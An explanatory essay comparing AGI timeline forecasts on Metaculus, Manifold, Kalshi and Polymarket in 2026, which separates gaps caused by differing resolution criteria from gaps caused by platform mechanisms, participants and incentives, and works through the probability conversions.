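# Why forecasting platforms give different dates for AGI, and how to divide the gap between definitions and mechanisms

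## What the platforms say about AGI and why their numbers differ

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Companies, researchers and forecasters each use their own test for it, and some of these tests are much easier to pass than others. Four websites publish running forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Metaculus collects predictions from volunteers. Manifold runs a market in play money. Kalshi and Polymarket are real-money exchanges, where a contract pays one dollar if an event happens and nothing otherwise.

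The platforms' numbers differ, and so do their units, since Metaculus publishes dates and the others mostly publish percentages. The table below gives figures from 2026. The dates come from a list of AGI questions on Metaculus. The list is undated, but it shows a question about Italian gas storage on 15 May 2026 as resolved, so it is probably from that date or later. Manifold has a separate market for each year, including *Will we get AGI before 2028?* and *Will we get AGI before 2029?*, and a copy of a Metaculus question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* Kalshi's prices come from *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page where the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare offers Kalshi's contracts. The two Polymarket readings, taken a few weeks apart, come from a copy of Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2025) and from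 *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* on ClearMarket, a site that tracks Kalshi and Polymarket.

| Platform and question | Forecast | Captured |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: first "weakly general AI" | Median 3 September 2027 (23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029) | Between mid-May and October 2026 |
| Metaculus: first "general AI" | Median 8 November 2030 (26 March 2028 to October 2036) | Between mid-May and October 2026 |
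| Manifold: AGI before 2028 | 15% | Spring 2026 |
| Manifold: AGI before 2029 | 29% | Spring 2026 |
| Manifold: copy of the Metaculus "general AI" question | Expected year 2036.4 | Spring 2026 |
| Kalshi, shown by Solflare: OpenAI announces AGI | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 | April 2026 |
| Polymarket: OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | 14% | May 2026 |
| Polymarket, shown by ClearMarket: the same contract | 12% | 3 June 2026 |

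A median here is the date by which the forecast gives a 50% chance of AGI, and the range in brackets runs from the 25% date to the 75% date. The "expected" year on Manifold's copy is an average, which isn't directly comparable with a median because a small chance of a very late arrival pulls it upward. Most of these figures are at least six months old as of December 2026, and forecasts change. In the summer of 2025, the median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) was July 2032, about twenty months later than the median in the table.

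The platforms' forecasts for the end of 2027 are far apart. The Metaculus forecast puts the probability of "weakly general AI" by then above 50%. Kalshi's traders gave a 26% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI by then, and Manifold's traders gave a 15% chance of AGI itself.

Kalshi's contract gave a higher probability than Manifold's market, even though it covered a narrower event. The Kalshi contract was about OpenAI announcing that it has AGI, while the Manifold market was about anyone creating and announcing such a system. If OpenAI could only make the announcement truthfully, and everyone meant the same thing by AGI, the announcement could not be more likely than the wider event. Kalshi's traders may expect OpenAI to declare AGI on an easier standard than the one Manifold's traders have in mind. They may also simply think AGI is more likely, or the two markets may turn similar opinions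 into different prices. The two percentages alone can't show which of these explains the difference.

### How each kind of site produces a number

Forecasters on Metaculus submit predictions without buying anything. The Decoder's 2023 news article *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* describes a site where anyone can take part and a scoring system rewards accuracy and tracks each person's record. On a question about a date, each forecaster enters a date distribution, which spreads probability over the possible arrival dates. The site combines these distributions into a "community prediction", giving more weight to recent forecasts, and displays the median. Changing a forecast takes time but no money. The reward is mostly points and reputation, which can be slow to come. Metaculus opened the "general AI" question in August 2020 and scheduled it to close in December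 2199.

Manifold's users trade shares using a play currency called mana (Ṁ). The page for its market *Will we get AGI before 2032?* offers newcomers Ṁ1,000. Someone who thinks a market at 15% should be at 25% buys YES shares, and a formula raises the percentage with each purchase. Buying NO shares lowers it. The page shows the percentage after the last trade. Users who stake more move it more, and it doesn't show how many people looked at the market and agreed with it.

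The crowds on Manifold are also small. Its market for 2028 had 305 traders, and its copy of the Metaculus question had 23, while the original on Metaculus had about 1,900 forecasters. Prices can be strange when nobody cares enough to correct them. In 2025, for example, Manifold showed a 21% chance of a "discovery of matter outside our 3D space" before 2032.

Kalshi and Polymarket work like small stock exchanges. Traders post offers to buy or sell at a price, and a trade happens when two offers meet. According to Polymarket, a Yes share priced at 14 cents means a 14% chance. The reasoning is that anyone who thought the chance was higher could buy at 14 cents and expect a profit, and their buying would push the price up.

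In practice there are two prices, one for buying a Yes share and one for selling it, and the displayed percentage lies about halfway between them. In November 2026, one outcome on Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* had a displayed chance of 7%. A Yes share cost 11.1 cents and a No share cost 96.8 cents, and buying No at 96.8 cents amounts to selling Yes at 3.2. A trader who put the chance at 9% would have expected to lose money by buying either share, and so had no reason to trade. The displayed 7% was therefore compatible with any belief between about 3% and 11%.

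Differences like that tend to be widest where few people trade, and AGI contracts attract little trading. ClearMarket put total trading in Polymarket's OpenAI contract at about $78,000 some seven months after the contract opened. By contrast, The Information reported in late 2025 that bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million.

### Definition effect and platform effect

Every forecasting question has resolution criteria, the written rules for what makes it resolve YES, or on which date it resolves, and who decides. The criteria for the questions in the table differ a great deal. Metaculus uses lists of tests, Manifold uses a general description of humanlike intelligence, and both exchanges use an announcement by OpenAI. The **definition effect** is the part of a gap between two forecasts that comes from different resolution criteria. The **platform effect** is the part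 that would remain if both platforms asked exactly the same question.

To divide the gap between Kalshi's 26% and Manifold's 15%, we would need to know what probability Manifold's traders give the Kalshi question, with its wording and deadline unchanged. The difference between that number and Manifold's 15% would be the definition effect, since only the question changes, and the remaining difference from Kalshi's 26% would be the platform effect. That third number is usually missing. Getting it requires matched questions, which have the same resolution criteria and deadline on two platforms.

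One of the two effects can also raise a forecast while the other lowers it. Two platforms could then publish the same percentage even though they ask different questions of people with different views, so agreement between published numbers is weaker evidence than it seems.

The platform effect has three parts:

- The **mechanism effect** comes from how the platform turns forecasts or trades into one published number.
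- The **participant effect** comes from different people forecasting.
- The **incentive effect** comes from what forecasters gain or lose, including the cost of tying up their money.

For example, two hypothetical sites, A and B, might each carry a question called "AGI by 2031?", with A showing 40% and B showing 25%. Any one of the causes could produce this gap by itself.

Suppose the same people forecast on two platforms, A and B, under the same rules and for the same rewards, but the platforms' questions define AGI differently. A's question requires an AI that passes a set of university exams. B's requires that and a robot that can cook dinner in a kitchen it has never seen. Everyone gives the exams a 40% chance of being passed by the deadline and, if they are, a 62.5% chance that the cooking requirement is also met in time. The forecast is therefore 40% on A and 25% on B, and the 15-point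 gap is due entirely to the definitions, because the forecasters agree on both probabilities.

If both sites used the same resolution criteria and the same five forecasters, whose estimates were 15%, 20%, 25%, 60% and 80%, their published numbers would still differ because of a mechanism effect. Site A would publish the average, 40%, while Site B would publish the median, 25%.

A participant effect can arise simply because two sites have different users. Sites A and B both publish the middle estimate and award points, but A's users are mostly software engineers and B's are mostly economists. The engineers' middle estimate is 40% and the economists' is 25%.

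The incentive effect is less obvious. Let the same traders use both sites, let them all believe that the chance is 40%, and let both sites display a market price. On A they play for points, and the price settles at 40. On B they play for dollars, and they expect a dollar to be worth half as much to them in a world with AGI, say because everyone will be much richer. At 25 cents, a Yes share gives them a 40% chance of gaining 75 cents. That is 30 cents on average, which they count as 15. It also gives them a 60% chance of losing 25 cents, which is 15 cents on average. The gain and the loss balance, so nobody wants to buy or sell at 25 cents, and the price stays there. Yet not one of these traders believes in 25%. (Real exchanges also hold traders' money until a contract settles, which can distort long-dated prices in a different way.)

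In practice, the three parts of the platform effect change together. A site that switched from points to dollars would change what its users stand to gain, but it would also lose some users and attract others, and it might have to rebuild its market. Even a perfectly matched pair of questions therefore measures only the platform effect as a whole.

### Why it matters which effect it is

A definition effect is not a disagreement about the future, because the forecasts are about different events. In the story about exams and cooking, one person can consistently give both numbers, and which one to use depends on which event matters for the purpose. An accounting firm may care about the exams, while someone planning a care home probably needs the robot. Averaging the two forecasts would give 32.5%, which is not a meaningful estimate for either event.

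With a platform effect, there is only one event, and the same evidence bears on it wherever people forecast it. The figures of 40% and 25% can't both be the best reading of that evidence, and possibly neither is. This need not be anyone's mistake. In the story about dollars, every trader is sensible and the price is sound as a price, but it isn't a good estimate of the probability. Someone who knew how the traders valued their dollars could correct it. The difference between the engineers and the economists is harder to correct. Each group may know something the other doesn't, in which case a better estimate would draw on what both know, and neither site publishes one.

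Published gaps are rarely this clean, partly because the meaning of a question can change while its wording stays the same. In early 2025 *Forecasting AGI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compared Manifold and Metaculus, the two sites that don't use real money. Manifold gave about an even chance of AGI before 2028, and Metaculus gave an even chance by the middle of 2030. The post also noted that their resolution criteria differed. About a year later, Manifold had the later date. The Metaculus median for "general AI" had moved out to 2032 and back to late 2030, close to where it began. Over roughly the same period, Manifold's probability of AGI before 2028 had fallen from about 50% to 15%, and by late 2025 The Information had reported that Manifold gave even odds of AGI arriving before or after 2036.

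These Manifold figures may not all come from the same market. But if they are roughly comparable, a fixed difference in wording can hardly explain the flip. Manifold's traders may have changed their minds about AI or about what would count as AGI, or other traders may have taken over. The market's description is open to different readings, and in November 2025 a moderator added a note saying that the market resolves NO if another Manifold market rules out AGI for 2027 and every earlier year, but that a YES there only starts a closer look at the details. A trader who read this as a stricter standard had good reason to sell, even if they still expected the same abilities from AI by 2028.

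## Putting the forecasts on one scale and one date

In late 2025 The Information reported that Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI during 2026, and compared this with Manifold's even odds for 2036. It is hard to tell from these figures which traders expected AGI sooner, because the first is a probability for a single year and the second is a median date. A median of 2036 is compatible with either a 2% or a 14% chance for 2026. To compare the platforms, we need to choose one deadline and find the probability each gave, on the same day, to AGI arriving before it. The exchanges already publish numbers in this form, so most of the work is converting the dates from Metaculus.

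Converting percentages to median years would be worse, because a one-year gap between medians doesn't always represent the same amount of disagreement. On the latest list from Metaculus, the "general AI" forecast reaches 50% in November 2030 but 75% only in October 2036, so each extra percentage point takes almost three months. If a second group of forecasters had the same curve but five points lower, their median would be about 14 months later. On the "weakly general AI" question, the curve climbs from 50% to 75% in 26 months, so the same five points would move the median by only about five months. Judging by medians, the groups would seem to disagree nearly three times as much about "general AI" as about "weakly general AI".

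### From quartiles to a probability

The three dates that Metaculus displays are quartiles. Straight-line interpolation assumes that probability builds up at a constant rate between them. For "general AI", the 25% date is 26 March 2028 and the 50% date is 8 November 2030, which is 957 days later. The first day of 2030 comes 646 days into that period, or about two thirds of the way through. Adding two thirds of 25 points, about 17, to the initial 25% gives a chance of about 42% for "general AI" before 2030.

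The probability for the first day of 2028 is harder to estimate, because that day falls 85 days before the 25% date and there is no earlier quartile to draw a line from. Extending the same line backwards gives 23%. Drawing a new line from zero on the day of the forecast to 25% on the 25% date gives 21%. For "weakly general AI", the 2030 deadline falls just after the last quartile, so the chance must be slightly above 75%.

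| Forecast | Captured | Before 2028 | Before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: "general AI" | Between late June and October 2026 | 21–23% | 42% |
| Metaculus: "weakly general AI" | Between late June and October 2026 | 54% | 76% |
| Kalshi: OpenAI announces AGI | 3 April 2026 | 26% | 44% |

The quartiles alone show only that the 42% estimate should lie between 25% and 50%. But real forecasts are fairly smooth, and other reasonable curves give similar answers. A log-normal curve, which rises quickly at first and has a long tail of late dates, gives 44% when fitted to the same quartiles. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Atkinson used another curve of this general kind, the gamma distribution, to turn several published AGI forecasts into probabilities by year. The error is probably about two or three points for dates between two quartiles, and somewhat more for dates outside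 them.

The estimate is unnecessary for a live Metaculus question. Users can switch the chart to "Cumulative Probability" and point at a date to see the community's exact probability that AGI will arrive before then.

### The agreement between Metaculus and Kalshi

In the table, Metaculus' "general AI" forecast and Kalshi's prices are only two points apart for 2030, which is within the interpolation error, and three to five points apart for 2028. This closeness is odd because Kalshi's contract depends on an announcement by OpenAI, while Metaculus requires a system that passes a list of tests, whoever builds it.

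Agreement like this needs explaining as much as a gap does, because a definition effect and a platform effect may offset each other. Suppose Metaculus' forecasters would answer 55% if asked Kalshi's question. The definition effect would then raise the forecast by 13 points, from 42% to 55%, and the platform effect would lower it by 11 points, from 55% to Kalshi's 44%. The 55% is invented, but the two published figures don't rule it out.

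However, this agreement may be a coincidence of timing, since the Kalshi prices are at least eleven weeks older than the Metaculus figures. On 20 June 2026, the Metaculus quartiles for "general AI" were March 2029, February 2033 and June 2041. Applying the same calculation to these quartiles gives only a 30% chance before 2030, and between 14% and 17% before 2028.

The Metaculus forecast isn't from the same day as Kalshi's prices either, but both forecasts seem to have been fairly steady that spring. Metaculus' chance for 2030 was about 32% at the end of October 2025, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasts, puts the median at around 2033 in early 2026. Octagon AI, a site that publishes reports on Kalshi's contracts, listed a Yes share for 2030 at 48 cents and a No share at 57 cents (equivalent to selling Yes at 43), apparently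 before mid-March. Those prices were compatible with any belief from 43% to 48%, though Octagon AI reported 48% as the implied probability. Kalshi's 44% in April falls within that range.

In the spring of 2026, the Metaculus and Kalshi forecasts for 2030 were about 14 points apart. Metaculus' forecast had risen to 42% by the later list. If Kalshi's traders reacted to the same news, their price also rose and the gap remained.

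With the June figures, Metaculus instead resembles Manifold, whose traders gave AGI a 15% chance before 2028. This match is as suspect as the other one.

### How fast a snapshot goes out of date

As the "general AI" median on Metaculus moved past 2032 and back, the chance of arrival before a fixed date changed too. The last column below estimates that chance by applying the straight-line method to each set of quartiles that Metaculus displayed. The quartiles for the end of October 2025 come from a list beside Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), the page for the "weakly general AI" question.

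| Captured | 25% date | Median | 75% date | Chance before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 | 48% |
| August 2025 | November 2027 | July 2032 | December 2041 | 36% |
| End of October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 | 32% |
| 20 June 2026 | March 2029 | February 2033 | June 2041 | 30% |
| Between late June and October 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 | 42% |

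The chance rose by 12 points between the last two rows, in about four months at most. Comparing one platform's June figure with another's October figure could therefore introduce a 12-point error from the difference in dates alone. That is close to the whole gap between Metaculus and Kalshi in the spring.

Forecast dates also move later as time passes without AGI arriving. In February 2025 the Metaculus forecast put roughly 20% on dates before 20 June 2026. Those dates passed without the question resolving, so a forecaster who learned nothing else should have removed that 20% and scaled up the remaining probabilities to total 100%. The new median would be the date where the old curve reached 60%, around the middle of 2033. The actual median on 20 June 2026 was February 2033. By the same calculation, the chance of AGI before 2030 should have fallen from 48% to about 35%, and it actually fell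 to 30%.

This arithmetic is rough, and its median could be off by a year. Some people also joined the question during those sixteen months, and others never updated their forecasts. But most of what looks like growing pessimism about AI between early 2025 and mid-2026 could simply be the effect of waiting. Waiting can't explain the change in the second half of 2026, because it pushes the forecast later, and the forecast moved more than two years earlier.

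Deadline contracts also change in value as time passes. If there is no news, a contract on AGI before 2027 should lose value through 2026, while one with a 2030 deadline should lose much less. A contract's price can therefore change over a few months even if no trader has changed their view of AI.

If same-day figures don't exist, the next best option is to use readings of the faster-moving forecast from before and after the other platform's date, such as the October and June readings around Kalshi's April prices. If the two readings are close, the forecast was probably near them in between. If they are far apart, the comparison's margin of error should cover the whole range between them.

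### Forecasts that assume AGI will arrive

Some forecasts answer a question that begins with an "if". A survey might ask people to assume that AGI arrives by 2100 and then to give a date. If their median is 2040, they are not saying that there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2040. To get that figure, we have to multiply by the chance that the assumption is true:

P(AGI by 2040) = P(AGI by 2040, given that it arrives by 2100) × P(it arrives by 2100)

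If a survey gives a 50% chance of AGI by a given date, assuming it arrives by 2100, and the chance of arrival by 2100 is 70%, the unconditional chance is 35%. Comparing the survey's 50% directly with a market price of 35% would show a 15-point gap even though the forecasts agree. Prediction markets with a fixed deadline don't need this conversion, because a contract on AGI before 2040 resolves NO if AGI arrives later or never.

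Readers can make a similar mistake with conditional questions on Metaculus. In one, forecasters estimate how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, and the median on the latest list is 28.1. Adding this to the "weakly general AI" median of September 2027 gives January 2030, but that isn't a forecast of the date by which superintelligence has a 50% chance of existing. The 28.1-month estimate is conditional on weak AGI arriving, and adding the medians of skewed distributions generally doesn't give the median of the total. If the wait doesn't depend on when weak AGI arrives, the true median is later than January 2030, because both distributions have long right tails.

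The main "general AI" question has no separate option for "never". Its range ends in December 2199, but forecasters can put probability beyond that date, and in August 2025 they put 1.4% there. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the site scores that probability like the answer to a yes-or-no question about whether the result will fall outside the range, so a forecaster's score doesn't depend on whether they meant the year 2250 or no AGI at all.

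Such a small amount barely changes a median. Dropping the 1.4% and scaling up the rest would move the August 2025 median about seven weeks earlier. It changes an average much more, because counting that 1.4% as the year 2199 instead of 2032 makes the average date more than two years later. Manifold's expected year for its copy of the question is also an average, over a range ending in 2100. Curves with very different chances before 2030 could produce the same expected year, so Manifold's separate yearly markets are the better source.

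### Percentage points or log-odds

Once both forecasts are probabilities for the same deadline, the simplest way to measure the gap is to subtract one from the other. Percentage points are the right unit when the expected loss grows in proportion to the probability. A company that would lose $100 million if AGI arrived before 2030 has an expected loss of $44 million at Kalshi's probability of 44% and $30 million at Metaculus' June figure of 30%. The 14-point gap changes the company's expected loss by $14 million, as would a gap between 2% and 16%.

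Percentage points can be a misleading measure of disagreement near 0% and 100%, though. Moving from 50% to 51% takes very little evidence, while moving from 0.1% to 1.1% means thinking the event eleven times as likely. Log-odds correct for this. They are the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1−p), where p is the event's probability. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 30% is about −0.85, and 1% is about −4.6. Multiplying the odds by a given factor moves the log-odds by the same amount wherever the forecast started. Metaculus' scoring also uses logarithms. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% increases the site's log score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it doesn't.

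The spring gap between Kalshi and Metaculus grows with the deadline when measured in percentage points, from between 9 and 12 points for 2028 to 14 points for 2030. It hardly changes when measured in odds, with Kalshi's odds between 1.7 and 2.2 times those of Metaculus for 2028 and 1.8 times for 2030. The growth in points makes it seem that something about the later deadline drives the platforms apart. But since the ratio of the odds hardly changes, one steady difference between the platforms could account for both gaps, and I would look for that before proposing a separate cause for each year.

 

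The choice of scale also affects how a gap divides. Suppose one platform gives 10%, another gives 50%, and changing only the definition moves the first platform's forecast from 10% to 30%. The definition accounts for half of the gap in percentage points but 61% in log-odds, because going from 10% to 30% multiplies the odds by almost four, while going from 30% to 50% multiplies them by only 2.3. Both answers are valid, so whoever divides the gap should choose the scale before seeing the results.

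For AGI before 2030, where forecasts are mostly between 30% and 80%, the two scales usually give similar results. Log-odds are more useful for near deadlines and for comparing gaps across several deadlines. They become unreliable for probabilities near zero, where small quirks of a platform look like large disagreements. Prices of one cent and two cents differ by 0.7 in log-odds, more than the gap between Kalshi and Metaculus for 2030. Metaculus doesn't accept forecasts below 0.1% on yes-or-no questions, so a forecaster who thinks the chance is one in a million has to enter one in a thousand.

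## Comparing the resolution criteria clause by clause

Two forecasts with the same deadline may be about very different events. Metaculus' two questions each list four tests, and a single AI system must be able to pass all four. The forecast date therefore depends on the test that takes longest to pass, and the probability of passing all four by a given date can't be higher than the probability of passing the hardest one. Manifold's markets and the exchanges' contracts have much shorter criteria, which leave more to the judgment of whoever decides the outcome.

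### The tests on Metaculus

The list for "weakly general AI" requires a system that can do the following:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges chat by text with people and programs and try to tell them apart
- score at least 90% on a Winograd-type test, where it has to work out what a pronoun refers to (in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", what is too big?)
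- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages
- learn the 1984 Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play

In early 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, argued that the Atari game was the only criterion left to meet. According to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), Mollick said GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd test and GPT-4 the SAT. This is slightly generous to GPT-3, since OpenAI reported Winograd scores just under 90% for it, but later models do far better.

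The Turing test is more doubtful. GPT-4.5 passed as human in five-minute conversations, and Metaculus would have to decide whether that is enough for a Loebner medal. The post *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* calls this clause the hardest of the four because only it has an opponent trying to make the system fail.

Specialised programs explored all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge years ago, but they needed far more than 100 hours of play and couldn't have taken an exam. General models now seem to have most of the relevant skill. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test made of unfamiliar games, in which GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. That doesn't satisfy the clause, since Montezuma's Revenge runs in real time and requires good timing. But it suggests that what's missing may be a public attempt at the game.

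The "general AI" question has a much harder Turing test. It lasts two hours, participants can exchange text, images and audio, and the judges are told to unmask the computer. The system must also be able to control a robot that assembles a detailed model car, such as a 1:8 scale Ferrari, from instructions written for people. It must average 90% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and solve 90% of the interview-level programming problems in the APPS collection on the first attempt. A single system must pass all four tests, and it must be able to explain its exam answers and report on its progress with the car.

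Leading models have already passed 90% on MMLU. They can probably do the same on APPS, though developers rarely publish scores on it any more. There seems to be no public record of a two-hour Turing test that meets the description, and assembling the model car is probably further off. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) gave several language models control of a robotic arm, simulated walking robots and a real four-legged one. Such experiments test whether a model can control a robot's body at all, and assembling a kit with many small parts demands much more.

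Metaculus has relaxed its wording over time. For MMLU, the March 2026 copy of the "general AI" page in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* requires only a 90% average. The older text in the post *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* also required at least 75% in every subject. Metaculus has also dropped the older text's limit of fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, which would be very hard to check for a model trained on much of the web.

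Manifold's copy of the "general AI" question still has the 75% requirement, but it also has a commitment to resolve by the same criteria as Metaculus. If a system averaged 92% but got 70% in one subject, Manifold's traders could argue about which of the two applies.

### Descriptions and announcements

Manifold's yearly markets resolve YES if someone creates, and publicly announces, an AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, but there is no agreed test for this. In the comments on *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, an earlier market in the series, someone proposed a draft Turing test and traders objected. One had put money into the market because they thought the Turing test was a bad criterion and assumed the market would resolve YES only once AGI was obvious to the average person. Another trader could read the same description and expect a YES as soon as a system passed a good Turing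 test.

Manifold's *AGI When?* resolves to the year in which a system exists that could pass a high-quality, adversarial Turing test. For the details, it refers traders to either a Metaculus question by Matthew Barnett or a public bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor, without specifying which applies.

The contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket contain no test of an AI system. Under its one-sentence rule, Kalshi's OpenAI contract resolves Yes if OpenAI announces by the deadline that it has attained AGI. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* gives longer rules for a second Kalshi contract. The company must say explicitly that it has achieved AGI, and phrases like "near-AGI" or "AGI-level" don't count. A private company qualifies only if at least two of the listed news sources cover it.

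Small differences in these rules could change how a market resolves. Manifold's *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?* counted a claim by a top executive such as Sam Altman, so a remark by Altman on a podcast would have been enough. Kalshi might not treat the same remark as an announcement by OpenAI.

| Question | Capability required | Robotics | Evidence or announcement | Who judges | Deadline |
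|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: "weakly general AI" | Four tests | None | Evidence that one system can pass them | Metaculus | None in practice (closes in 2200) |
| Metaculus: "general AI" | Four harder tests | Model car | Demonstration, developers' statement or committee vote | Metaculus, or the committee | None in practice (closes in 2199) |
| Manifold: yearly markets | Any intellectual task | None | The system exists and someone has announced it | Market's creator or moderators | Start of the named year |
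| Manifold: "AGI When?" | High-quality Turing test | None | A system exists that could pass | Market's creator or moderators | Range ends in 2050 |
| Kalshi: OpenAI | None | None | OpenAI's announcement | Kalshi, relying on OpenAI | Start of 2027, 2028 or 2030 |
| Kalshi: any company | None | None | Explicit official announcement | Kalshi, relying on listed sources | Several, up to the start of 2031 |
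| Polymarket: OpenAI | None | None | OpenAI's announcement | Holders of a crypto token, if anyone disputes the result | 31 December 2026 |

The questions also differ in what must happen by the deadline. Suppose a company finishes an AGI in December 2029 and keeps it secret until February 2030. "AGI When?" should resolve to 2029, because the system existed then. A Manifold market for AGI before 2030 and Kalshi's contracts for that deadline should both resolve NO.

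### What one forecast implies about another

The **YES-region** of a question is the set of possible futures in which it resolves YES. Two questions with the same YES-region are equivalent, so a consistent forecaster must give them the same probability. The Kalshi and Polymarket contracts on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027 are nearly equivalent, although different people would decide how each one resolves.

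If B resolves YES in every future where A does, A is contained in B, and A's probability can't exceed B's. For example, a question with an early deadline is contained in the same question with a later one. If two questions overlap but each can also resolve YES without the other, either can have the higher probability. A's probability minus B's equals the chance that only A resolves YES minus the chance that only B does.

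The criteria for "general AI" overlap with those for "weakly general AI" but omit Montezuma's Revenge. A system could therefore meet the harder list without anyone having shown that it could play the game. Such a system could very probably learn the game, so the order of the two forecasts is sensible, but the rules don't guarantee that order.

The criteria for the Metaculus "general AI" question and Manifold's yearly markets also overlap only partly. An AI that can do every intellectual task might be unable to control a robot that builds a car, and one that passes Metaculus's four tests might still fail at ordinary office work. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* asks whether the system that resolves the Metaculus question will be general enough for the market's creator to call it AGI. Traders gave a 76% chance that it won't be. Only seven people had traded, so the number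 means little, but it shows that some forecasters take the possibility seriously.

Kalshi's and Manifold's criteria only partly overlap, but comparing them still helps explain the gap between Kalshi's 26% and Manifold's 15% for 2028. If there were no platform effect, there would have to be at least an 11% chance that OpenAI announces AGI before 2028 and Manifold's market still resolves NO. That chance would have to be higher if another company might reach AGI without an announcement from OpenAI. Anyone who thinks it is too high must attribute part of the gap to a platform effect.

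### A test with Kalshi's own prices

Kalshi's two contracts allow a cleaner check, since any announcement by OpenAI is also an announcement by a company. However, the OpenAI contract is looser, so Kalshi might pay out on it alone if OpenAI announced an "AGI-level" system. That case should account for only a small part of the probability.

According to PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2026), the any-company contract stood at 57% for 2030 on 28 March 2026. Six days later, Solflare had the OpenAI contract at 44% for the same deadline. The any-company contract is priced higher, as it should be, and the 13-point difference is the implied chance that another company announces AGI before 2030 and OpenAI doesn't. Neither the six-day gap nor a bid–ask spread of about five cents, which Kalshi's OpenAI contract had earlier in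 the year, is likely to account for the difference.

The capture date matters more if we use other price readings. Solflare's undated page lists the any-company contract at 71% for 2030. Subtracting the April price for OpenAI from that would more than double the implied chance, to 27 points, but some or all of the increase could come from a change in the market between the two captures.

The any-company contract fails a simpler test: an announcement before July must be at least as likely as one before April. On 28 March its prices implied a 51% chance of an announcement before April 2028 but only a 48% chance of one before July 2028. In principle, a trader can make a safe profit by buying Yes on July and No on April, since at least one must pay a dollar. If the displayed prices were midpoints and each contract had a five-cent spread, the pair would cost $1.02 and the trader could lose money.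 With two-cent spreads it would cost 99 cents, leaving a penny of profit before fees, perhaps after more than two years. Errors of two or three points can survive in a market like this because hardly anyone gains by correcting them.

The prices for OpenAI and for any company are logically consistent but hard to reconcile across deadlines. OpenAI's probability rises by 18 points between the 2028 and 2030 deadlines, from 26% to 44%, while the probability for any company rises by only 6 points between April 2028 and 2030. At least 12 of OpenAI's 18 points must therefore come from scenarios in which some company has announced AGI before April 2028. In most of these, presumably, a rival announces first and OpenAI follows. That could well happen, because a company may find it easier to announce AGI once a competitor has. But the two markets may also just have had different traders who never compared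 the prices.

### The event and the ruling

A contract pays according to a ruling, and the ruling can be wrong or at least surprising. The probability of a YES is therefore the sum of two parts:

P(YES) = P(event) × P(YES ruling, given the event) + P(no event) × P(YES ruling, given no event)

Suppose traders think there is a 40% chance that an AI will meet the description by the deadline. If one does, they see a 75% chance that the judge will resolve the question YES, and if none does, they see a 5% chance of a mistaken YES. The market should then stand at 33%, seven points below the traders' forecast of AGI. Those seven points count as part of the definition effect because the resolution criteria include who decides.

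The risk is greatest where the description is vague. In February 2026, experts reached opposite verdicts on the same AI systems. Eddy Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that human-level machine intelligence had arrived by any reasonable criteria. According to Duraisamy's summary in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here* (2026), they see a problem with definitions based on doing almost everything a human can do, because it isn't clear which human is meant. If the standard combines the abilities of all experts, no individual person meets it.

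Gary Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro disagreed. *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026) reports their view that such claims replace the original standard of robustness and reliability with benchmark scores, and that high scores don't show that a system can handle novelty. Manifold's "any intellectual task" criterion could support either verdict. A trader in those markets has to forecast both what AI will be able to do and which side the judge will take.

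Leaving the decision to experts doesn't remove the problem. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* referred to the Metaculus question but also required industry experts to agree. One trader refused to bet because they considered industry experts biased. Another bet NO because of Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system, so they evidently thought the Metaculus list still applied.

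The event is easier to observe on the exchanges, and the doubtful cases are about wording. Kalshi's terms for another of its AI contracts allow the exchange to review an outcome at its sole discretion before paying. Polymarket's contract relies on a consensus of credible reporting, and ClearMarket notes that the contract has no tie-break if the sources disagree. Approved users propose Polymarket's result through a system called UMA, and if someone disputes it, the holders of UMA's token vote. If OpenAI published a post about its "first AGI-class model", Kalshi's staff and the token holders could easily reach different rulings.

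### Why a YES can come late or early

Obsolete tests can delay a resolution even when nobody doubts that AI has the ability they measure. The organisers of the Loebner Prize no longer run it, so in March 2025 Metaculus resolved a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), as ambiguous. Its few forecasters had given a median of July 2031. The "weakly general AI" question stayed open because its clause requires only a test of the same type, not the actual medal. To meet that clause, somebody still has to run such a test or persuade Metaculus that an earlier one was close enough.

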